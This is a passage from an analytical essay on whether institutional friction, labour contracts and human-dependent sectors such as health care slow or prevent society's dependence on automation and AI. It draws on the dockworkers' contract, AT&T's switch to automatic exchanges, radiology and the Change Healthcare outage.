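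The controls were possible partly because the SEC has authority over every American stock exchange and broker. A market-wide halt stops all of them at once, so no firm loses business to a rival by stopping. The boards in Critch's story had no such protection when they gave up their check-ins. Neither did the New York exchange in 2010, when it slowed trading and its competitors did not. Automated companies that could move their operations abroad would be harder to stop together, because no single regulator has authority over all of them.

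Trading can also pause without much harm. An investor who has to wait 15 minutes to sell shares is seldom much worse off, whereas a hospital or an electricity grid cannot stop while engineers look for a fault. Many factories fall in between, and spare stock helps them keep control of an automated system because they can switch it off while production continues. A carmaker with two days' supply of parts could switch off its automated purchasing for an afternoon, but one that receives parts hourly would soon have to stop production.

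A fall of 7% is easy to detect, too. An independent company calculates the S&P 500 every second, so the exchanges need not rely on trading firms to report their own mistakes. Parts of AI-run production could have equally simple limits. For example, a company could cap what its purchasing software may spend in an hour and connect the cap to an automatic stop, which Knight failed to do. A board would have no comparable number for detecting that its management software was serving the owners less and less, especially if the same software wrote the board's reports.

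Finally, regulators learned from failures that the market survived. Exchanges could cancel the trades made at absurd prices in 2010, and Knight's loss was financial, so regulators had time to write better rules before the next crisis. Human skill can decline gradually without any such warning, and halting the system for 15 minutes cannot bring back the missing experts.

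## Container ports and telephone exchanges: what slows automation

Share trading passed from people to computers within about a decade. Most industries change more slowly, and according to the counterargument from institutional friction, they will continue to do so or will never automate fully. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts have a contract that bars full automation until 2030. The telephone company AT&T did not finish replacing its operators with machines until 1978, 89 years after an inventor had shown how to connect calls without them.

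### The dockworkers' contract

On 1 October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union, began a three-day strike. According to Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted* (2025), the strike raised shipping prices and left cargo piled up at 36 ports. Automation was the last issue to be settled, and the two sides reached a deal in January 2025, six days before a second strike was due to begin. The ILA (2025) announced in February that nearly 99% of voting members had approved the contract.

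The United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations from Maine to Texas. Until 30 September 2030, its *Master Contract* bars members from developing fully automated terminals or using fully automated equipment to handle containers. The contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bars members from using remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.

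The contract allows remote control of new cranes that stack containers in the yard, provided a union member controls each container's movement. A terminal needs at least one operator for each of these cranes while it is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

An employer that wants other new technology has to negotiate before buying it. Local talks can last 120 days. If they fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. The deadlines add up to 210 days, plus the hearing. The union can therefore delay such technology and win conditions, but it has no veto.

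Carriers also pay three older charges, dating from 1960, 1971 and 1977, of up to $1 a ton each on containerised cargo that union members have not packed or unpacked. Two top up dockworkers' pay and the third funds their health care. The charges resemble the automation tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*, although nobody set their rates to match the harm containers did to others.

Unlike the voluntary agreement in that model, the dockworkers' contract is enforceable. Every employer on the coast works under it, and American antitrust law largely exempts terms that employers settle with a union. Dockworkers can see whether a crane has an operator. A terminal that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. A full year of fines would total less than $4 million, so a stoppage is probably the stronger deterrent.

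The dockworkers' contract is good evidence that competitors can jointly limit automation, but not that society gains when they do. The top hourly wage rises from $39 to $63 over the contract, and shippers and their customers will bear much of the cost. The union negotiated for dockworkers, who have no reason to aim for the level of automation that would be best for everyone.

### What automated terminals gain

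*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, compares the ten largest American container ports with ten foreign ones. All ten American ports had automated some paperwork or tracking, for example with gates that read a truck's details. Four of the American ports used automated equipment to move containers, compared with nine of the foreign ones. CBS News counts only three fully automated terminals in the United States, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where dockworkers belong to a different union from those on the East and Gulf coasts.

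American labour agreements explain part of the difference, and so does port size. One person told GAO that a terminal needs to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year to recover the investment in automation, and most American container ports handle fewer. Many foreign ports also transfer containers from one ship to another, which is easier to automate than loading trucks and trains.

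The results have been mixed. One American operator spent ten years rebuilding its terminals as a single automated one. It told GAO that capacity had doubled and that the terminal was now the most productive in the country, although the machines broke down more often than conventional ones. Labour costs rose, partly because the terminal handled more cargo. Two other operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another tried remotely operated yard cranes, found them slower and went back to the old ones, so the change was still easy to reverse at that early stage.

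Safety may be the clearest benefit. One terminal had two or three injuries a month before it installed automated cranes and none in the months afterwards.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and 25 of the 34 organisations GAO consulted were ports and terminal operators. GAO looked for independent studies but found too few to draw broad conclusions. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found little evidence worldwide that large-scale automation had paid for itself. The effect on jobs is also disputed. SupplyChainBrain describes a study commissioned by the West Coast union, which found that automation at two terminals eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* notes that changes in trade can outweigh automation's effect on employment.

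American operators told GAO that automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be nearly worn out. Suppose automating a terminal costs $1 billion and saves $25 a container. A terminal that handles 2.5 million containers a year would save $62.5 million annually and recover the cost in 16 years. One that handles 1 million would need 40 years, so its owner would not automate even if no union objected.

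### Competition between ports

A terminal in Savannah cannot take cargo from one in New York by automating its cranes, because the same labor contract binds both. Competitive pressure to automate has to come from ports outside that contract. An importer in Ohio can bring Asian goods through Los Angeles and send them on by rail, so automated terminals in Los Angeles could take business from the East Coast if they were clearly cheaper.

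They do not seem to be, which may be why the restraint has lasted. FreightWaves' *ILA* reports that the previous six-year contract, which ran to 2024, already barred equipment "devoid of human interaction", and employers have now accepted the ban again. The union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*, but it settled for a contract that allows remote yard cranes.

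The pay rise makes automation more attractive. If the whole $25 saving in the example came from wages, a rise from $39 to $63 an hour would increase the saving to about $40, and the large terminal would recover its investment in 10 years instead of 16. By 2030 employers may therefore have a stronger reason to resist the ban than they had in 2024.

The union's power also depends on how much work its members still do. The strike was effective because ships could not unload without them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will erode this kind of influence. If a terminal could keep running during a strike, the union would have less to bargain with, so each concession on technology could make the next one harder to refuse. This may already have happened to some extent on the West Coast, where S&P Global reported that the union had limited success in a later negotiation when it tried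 to offset the automation it had previously allowed.

Competition has not weakened the restraint on automation so far, but it has had little chance to. The restraint would face a harder test if automated terminals became so much cheaper that cargo began to leave the East Coast.

### Why AT&T took so long

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine in 1889 that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and automated its last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why it took so long. AT&T was the largest American firm for most of the twentieth century and had plenty of capital. It also made its own equipment, so no supplier could delay it.

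At first, automatic telephone switches were not good enough. AT&T tested its own in the early 1900s and found no real savings. By about 1917, the switches could match operators for speed and accuracy, and the company began recommending them for large cities.

Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. Callers asked for exchanges by name, and they could not dial those names until AT&T matched letters to the numbers on the dial. To automate its exchanges, the company also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire buildings, retrain staff, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to approve new prices.

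Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why a firm might not automate one task at a time. Each activity, such as billing, combines its own task with the shared task of connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by *α*/2, and using the same method for both lowers it by a further *β*. With a starting cost of 1, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, the cost of each activity, excluding the price of the machines, is as follows:

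| Connecting calls | The other task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.80 |
| Machines | People | 0.85 |
| Machines | Machines | 0.50 |
| People | Machines | 0.85 |

Automating only the task of connecting calls raises the cost from 0.80 to 0.85, even though the machine itself is cheaper than the operator, so the firm waits until it can change both tasks. In general, automating the shared task alone does not lower the cost if *β* is greater than *α*/2.

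In the same example, once the firm has automated both tasks, returning the calls to people would raise the cost from 0.50 to 0.85. The connections between tasks that delay automation can later make it hard to reverse, so slow adoption is not evidence that a technology will be easy to remove.

After AT&T had worked out how to connect calls by machine, it took another six decades to finish switching over, mainly because of small towns. Connecting calls by hand became much harder as a network grew, because a network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Machines therefore saved the most money in big cities, a pattern that was clear by 1940.

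| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share partly or fully automated by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

In the smaller cities that *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross) examines most closely, automation cut the number of telephone operators by nearly half, while telephone companies hired more clerks and mechanics. Later generations of young women were just as likely to have jobs, because offices and service businesses were hiring. But women who had been operators when their exchange was automated were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later.

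### Automation without competition

AT&T automated its switching completely, though it faced little competition. A 1913 settlement with the Justice Department had in effect made it a regulated monopoly, and by 1932 it served nearly 80% of American telephones. It automated mainly because manual switching could not keep up with its growth. In 1930 one observer expected it would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

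An industry can therefore become dependent on automation without competition. By 1978 nobody could have returned the American telephone network to manual switching at a tolerable cost. But *The AI Layoff Trap* predicts that a monopolist will not automate excessively, so the telephone network is better described as a case of dependence without a tragedy of the commons.

It is harder to say whether competition would have made AT&T automate faster. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. Feigenbaum and Gross use these countries to show that AT&T was not unusually slow, but state-owned postal services ran both networks, so they provide little evidence about competition. In the United States, a handful of independent companies bought Strowger's machines before AT&T did. Many of their exchanges were small and rural and struggled to staff a switchboard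 at night, which gave the companies a reason to automate other than fear of a rival.

Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed automation by dividing customers among several firms, leaving each with less business to pay for the machines. They cite research in which cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install efficient kilns. The Spanish factories that lost sales to robot users similarly had less business to pay for machines.

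Competition could still speed up automation through new companies, which have no existing operations to reorganise. One port operator told GAO that it might never have automated if it had not acquired undeveloped land, because converting an existing terminal would have cost too much. A new accounting or software firm can design its work around AI from the start. Few newcomers can build a harbour or a national telephone network, so friction will probably slow automation less in industries that are easy to enter than it did at ports and AT&T.

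### What "uses AI" means

In the latest US Census survey, 24.2% of businesses with employees said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, 61.9% said they had not, and 13.9% did not know (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). From December 2025 to May 2026, the share saying yes was between 17% and 20% (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share was higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7% over the six surveys to early October by Willison's calculation in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

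These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and then it began asking about use in any business function. Figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply that the adoption rate was just under 10% shortly before the change. It was about 18% at the end of the year. In October 2026, the bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The share of "do not know" answers rose by 4.3 percentage points in that survey, though nobody has established that the new wording caused the rise.

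Other surveys give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI*, 69% of firms in four countries used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

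None of these surveys measures dependence. A bakery that used a chatbot to write one advertisement counts as a user, and so does an insurer that could not process claims without AI.

Spending helps to separate the two. The business-payments company Ramp tracks what its customers pay for AI. Its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the top 1% typically spent $10,200. At that rate, the top firms would spend more than $120,000 per employee a year, as much as many skilled employees earn. These firms are mostly in technology, finance and technical services, and any serious dependence on AI is likely to appear there first.

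Spending is an imperfect measure of how much a firm depends on AI. AI prices fell by 21% in a month, so a firm could rely on AI more while paying less for it. A firm could also spend heavily on AI but keep enough trained staff to manage without it. It would be better to survey firms on how much of their normal output they could produce after a month without AI, and how long they would take to recover the rest.

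### AI as "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case that AI will spread gradually. Its examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, which have the same title, distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, early adoption and the later stage in which people adapt to the technology. At AT&T, most of the 89 years went into the later stages.

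Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. In their view, slowing down can gain time, but preserving existing arrangements for their own sake holds back beneficial progress.

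This claim is about the pace of automation and doesn't rule out eventual dependence. Electricity took decades to spread through factories, and modern societies now depend on it. If AI is normal in the same sense, friction may delay dependence without preventing it.

AI could also reduce this friction. AT&T needed people to redesign its billing, work out new procedures and train managers, and AI can already help with this kind of work. In *The AI Layoff Trap*'s example, cutting the integration cost *k* by a fifth would raise automation from 66.5% to about 83% of tasks, while the level that would be best for the firms jointly would rise only from 35% to about 44%. Friction in that model therefore limits automation beyond the joint optimum as well as total automation.

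Early signs suggest that AI can spread quickly from one kind of work to another. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, and spending on a chatbot does not show that a firm has reorganised around it. Even so, this increase took four months, whereas AT&T needed decades to change a single task.

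Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Reorganising a company is also open-ended, since managers may not know for years whether they chose well. If the gap persists, AI will be better at rewriting a firm's software than at deciding how the firm should work. Better software also can't shorten the 120 days that dockworkers have to negotiate, unless they agree.

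Kapoor and colleagues describe an opposing view, in which superintelligence removes all such obstacles. Even with clever plans for reorganising work, people would have to give up their legal power to refuse, or somebody would have to override it.

### Telling delay from prevention

For many years, adoption figures alone cannot show whether friction is delaying automation or preventing it. Suppose that in one industry, 5% of the firms still relying on people automate each year. About 23% will have automated after five years and 64% after twenty, and eventually nearly all of them will. In another industry, only 40% of firms could ever gain from automating, and an eighth of the remaining firms in that group automate each year. The share of all firms that have automated will be about 20% after five years and 37% after twenty, and it will never exceed 40%. After five years the two industries differ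 by only three percentage points, much less than the effect of rewording the Census question.

The reasons firms give for not automating are more useful than adoption rates for judging whether a delay will last. Small towns kept their telephone operators because machines cost too much for the number of calls, and that reason disappeared as the towns grew and the machines improved. Only 7% of the smallest cities had automated by 1940, and an observer then could easily have mistaken the delay for a permanent limit. A law or contract that restricts automation does not weaken merely because machines get cheaper, but it lasts only as long as its supporters have the power to defend it.

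Evidence of prevention would therefore have to come from a place where people held automation back for many years even though it was clearly profitable. It would also help to know whether the people who could do the work kept practicing it. If they did, an industry might avoid dependence even after it automated. The rule requiring one operator for each yard crane may preserve some fallback capacity, although remote operators could gradually lose the ability to work from the cab.

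The dockworkers' contract expires in September 2030, and what happens then will help show whether the union's ban prevents automation or only delays it. If automated terminals are much cheaper by then and the union still keeps its ban, the case that the ban prevents automation will be considerably stronger. If the union gives up the ban in exchange for higher pay or early retirement, the ban will only have delayed automation. But if automation still takes 16 years to pay for itself, a renewed ban will be weak evidence, because most employers would not have automated anyway.

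## Health care: a sector that still runs on human work

The dockworkers' ban on full automation lasts only as long as their union can defend it. Supporters of the bottleneck-sector argument expect some work to stay human even without a union, and health care is their usual example. They expect this work to take up a growing share of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. If most people end up nursing, teaching and looking after one another, they argue, society could hardly depend wholly on machines.

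### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the rising cost of live performance. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did in Schubert's day. Musicians' wages have risen anyway, because orchestras compete for people who could earn more in industries where productivity has grown. Hospitals and schools face the same cost pressure, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

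Suppose 100 workers earn the same wage. Half of them make goods and half provide care, so each sector takes half of total spending. Automation then cuts the cost of goods to a tenth. If people keep buying the same quantities, spending on goods falls from 50 to 5, while spending on care stays at 50. Goods then account for 5/55 of total spending, or about 9%, and care accounts for about 91%.

The goods sector no longer needs 45 of its workers. If people want goods and care in the same proportion as before, the 100 workers can produce about 82% more of each, with 9 making goods and 91 providing care. Automating goods further adds little. Even if goods required no labor, all 100 workers would be providing care, and output could only reach double its original level.

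This depends on people wanting the two sectors' output in fixed proportions. If they bought ten times as many goods when the price fell, each sector would keep half of spending. In American data for 1948 to 2001, prices rose fastest in industries where productivity grew slowly, which fits Baumol's account. But output also grew more slowly in those industries, so quantities did not stay in proportion.

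A sector's share of spending is also a poor guide to how much people rely on it. Farming fell from 7.7% of American output in 1930 to 0.7% in 2000, but Americans needed food just as much. In the example, the automated sector's share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, but people depend on it no less.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar idea to individual tasks. In their model, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions; Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3.

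If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*). The table shows the result for software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and for half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy.

| Elasticity *σ* | Gain from software | Gain from half of all paid work |
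|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At 0.3, unlimited free output from half of all workers' tasks raises total output by only 19% (the paper gives 18%). This figure leaves out whatever the replaced workers do next. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, total output would rise by about 48%.

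Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If automation continues as it has in American private business, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will, so a large human workforce in 2050 would not show whether full automation was coming. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points to a rival model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

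The forecasts rest on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how much work machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points. They also assume that people never take back a task once machines do it, so the model cannot be used to estimate what taking it back would cost.

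The bottleneck argument has a bigger difficulty, because the assumption that keeps human work valuable in this model also makes the automated tasks essential, which leaves the economy vulnerable when its machines fail. With *σ* at 0.3, making software infinitely productive raises output by 0.9%, but losing 90% of it cuts output by about half. The real loss would probably be smaller, since people would improvise and move resources around, but the asymmetry is important. Jones (2026) similarly concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can cause large losses.

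### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected AI to do their work better within five years, or ten at most. He has since said that he meant only the analysis of images.

IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites a count of 1,451 AI medical devices authorised in the United States by the end of 2025, 1,104 of them for radiology. The regulator's list had 1,614 entries by September 2026.

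Radiologists are still at work, and they have become busier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their number has grown by about 10% in ten years. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

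AI may have had little to do with radiologists' pay. Americans are getting older and more of them have health insurance, while the supply of radiologists has barely kept up with the population. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, there were 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022.

Reading scans is also only part of the job. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the reading, the same staff could handle about 56% more cases, and growth in cases at the recent pace would use up that capacity in about 14 years. The 36% figure may be out of date, though. One reader of the article objected that many radiologists now work remotely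 and do little except read images.

So far the software has not taken over even that part. Most products look for one condition in one kind of scan, and Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data the developer did not use. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to work out which findings are real. *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (Issue Number One, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools favourably, but only 46% said the tools' accuracy met expectations.

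Law and liability would limit the use of even an accurate product. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Software that works without a doctor has to pass a much stricter review, and its maker must prove that it will reject images it cannot handle. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that no doctor has checked, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease on its own, gets round this by promising to compensate clinics for the program's errors if they follow the instructions.

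It is hard to tell how much of radiology is a true bottleneck and how much is institutional friction. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, but the article argues against this. If the payment rules changed, many radiologists would lose their jobs if Katz is right, whereas the change would mostly affect how they spend the day if Mousa is right about the range of their work.

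Hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s supports Mousa's argument. After the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. None lost their jobs, because doctors ordered more scans. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. But as radiologists' employment grew, the switch also made them more dependent on machines, and they cannot work when the computers that store and display the scans are down.

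### Restrepo's opposing theory

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that all bottleneck work, meaning work that economic growth requires, will eventually be automated. He assumes that people will learn how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. His examples of bottleneck work include food, energy, logistics, science and security. Supplementary work, such as the arts, hospitality and customer support, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows.

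If people alone did some bottleneck task, its output would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would climb until even a very expensive machine became worth using. Baumol argued that the rising price of care draws workers into the sector, but in Restrepo's account it eventually justifies the cost of replacing them. Some supplementary work may stay human, but only where wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

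A worker's pay then cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. Suppose replacing each of ten workers would take 10 units of computing, so together they are worth 100 units. If the economy also has 100 units of computing, the workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive 10%, and with 9,900 units 1%, though their pay has not fallen. Restrepo's title refers to this decline in their importance. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his imagined economy nobody would notice much difference.

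Restrepo expects workers as a group to earn at least as much as before, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He accepts that this may fail if the zone has to compete for scarce land or energy. But he does not consider whether people would still know how to do the work. After a generation of relying on AI, they might have to relearn it first, as in Lambiotte's model, so he is assuming that going back would stay easy.

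Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise several objections. People watch sport to see human beings compete, so no amount of computing could replace the athletes. As people grow richer, they spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment, a shift that Restrepo's model rules out by assumption. Automation can also be possible long before it is affordable. Thompson et al. cite an estimate that for many visual tasks people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

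The last objection concerns timing, and falling AI prices could weaken it. The objection about sport is more fundamental, but it applies to health care only where patients are paying for human company, which may be true of a hospice nurse but is much less true of a radiologist whom the patient never meets. Restrepo also doubts that parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Thompson and colleagues concede that growth could continue without people if AI could do the tasks that growth requires, even if it never learned to do everything.

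Baumol, Jones and Tonetti, and Restrepo all ask how much work will be left for people, but a society could have plenty of human work and still be unable to function when its automated systems stop.

### Hospitals without Change Healthcare

On 21 February 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, the insurance group UnitedHealth, disconnected the systems. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024), Change handled 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three patient records. Pharmacies used it to fill prescriptions, and hospitals used it to check patients' insurance, send claims and receive payment.

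Doctors and nurses remained able to work that day, but nearly three weeks later, 74% of the hospitals that answered the survey still reported direct effects on patient care. Almost 40% said patients were having difficulty getting care because insurers' approvals were late. A treatment that needs an insurer's approval may have to wait even if the surgeon is ready.

Hospital staff fell back on manual work, telephoning insurers and submitting claims through insurers' own websites or on paper. HealthITSecurity's *Change Healthcare cyberattack affecting hospital finances, care access* reports that 81% of hospitals found their workarounds only somewhat successful, and 11% found them unsuccessful. Change's volume of 15 billion transactions a year, or about 41 million a day, helps explain why. If each transaction took a person five minutes, processing them all would take nearly 430,000 people working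 eight hours every day.

Hospitals' other option was to switch suppliers, but nearly two-thirds called this difficult or very difficult. Few had a second supplier connected and ready, much as the firms in the earlier example saved money by not reserving a backup AI supplier.

The disruption lasted far longer than the AI outage of September 2026. UnitedHealth restored electronic prescribing after about two weeks and began reconnecting medical claims after nearly four, but reconnecting did not clear the backlog. In the March survey, 44% of the hospitals with cash-flow problems expected the damage to their revenue to continue for another two to four months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*.

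About half of the nearly 1,000 responding hospitals put the effect on their revenue at $1 million a day or more, which adds up to almost half a billion dollars a day. Much of this revenue was delayed, not permanently lost, but hospitals have to pay their nurses even when insurers pay late. SANS's *AHA Survey* (2024) reports that the government brought forward $2.5 billion in Medicare and Medicaid payments. That equals about five days of those hospitals' missing revenue. UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion.

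The hospitals' figures may be too high, because they come from a trade association that was asking the government for help, and the worst-affected hospitals had the most reason to answer. Even so, the survey is good evidence that a sector with millions of human workers can depend on one automated system. Change's system was ordinary software, and the criminals caused the failure, but a hospital waiting for an approval would have been no better off if a faulty AI model had caused it.

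### What human work protects

Sectors that rely on human work can protect people's income. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the excess automation disappears if displaced workers recover their full wages elsewhere, and a growing care sector is one place where they might. Households and governments still have to pay for the care, which is easier if cheaper goods leave them with more to spend.

Human work also gives people bargaining power. A hospital cannot collect Medicare's payment for a scan until a doctor has read it, so radiologists can hold out for better pay or refuse software they distrust. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that governments are likely to listen to citizens whose labour they need. But this bargaining power weakens as the work becomes less necessary. If Restrepo is right that the remaining human work is supplementary, a strike would inconvenience people without stopping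 the economy.

Keeping a person in the job doesn't guarantee that they can do it unaided. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts and found barely half of the cancers, while a second group read the same films without prompts and found 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, which suggests that many of the specialists took the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. The drop in the number of growths that Polish endoscopists found after AI arrived raises a similar concern about skill. In both cases, a rule that a doctor must sign every report would preserve the job without preserving the doctor's independent judgement.

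Human work also does not guarantee that supplies keep coming. Hospital staff could telephone insurers, but they could not rebuild Change's network. They could do just as little if automated drug factories or power stations failed, however many people the hospital employed. Staff did give hospitals a partial fallback, because a fully automated clinic would have had nobody to make the calls. To keep treating patients normally, hospitals would also have needed a second claims network with spare capacity and enough cash to last until it was running.
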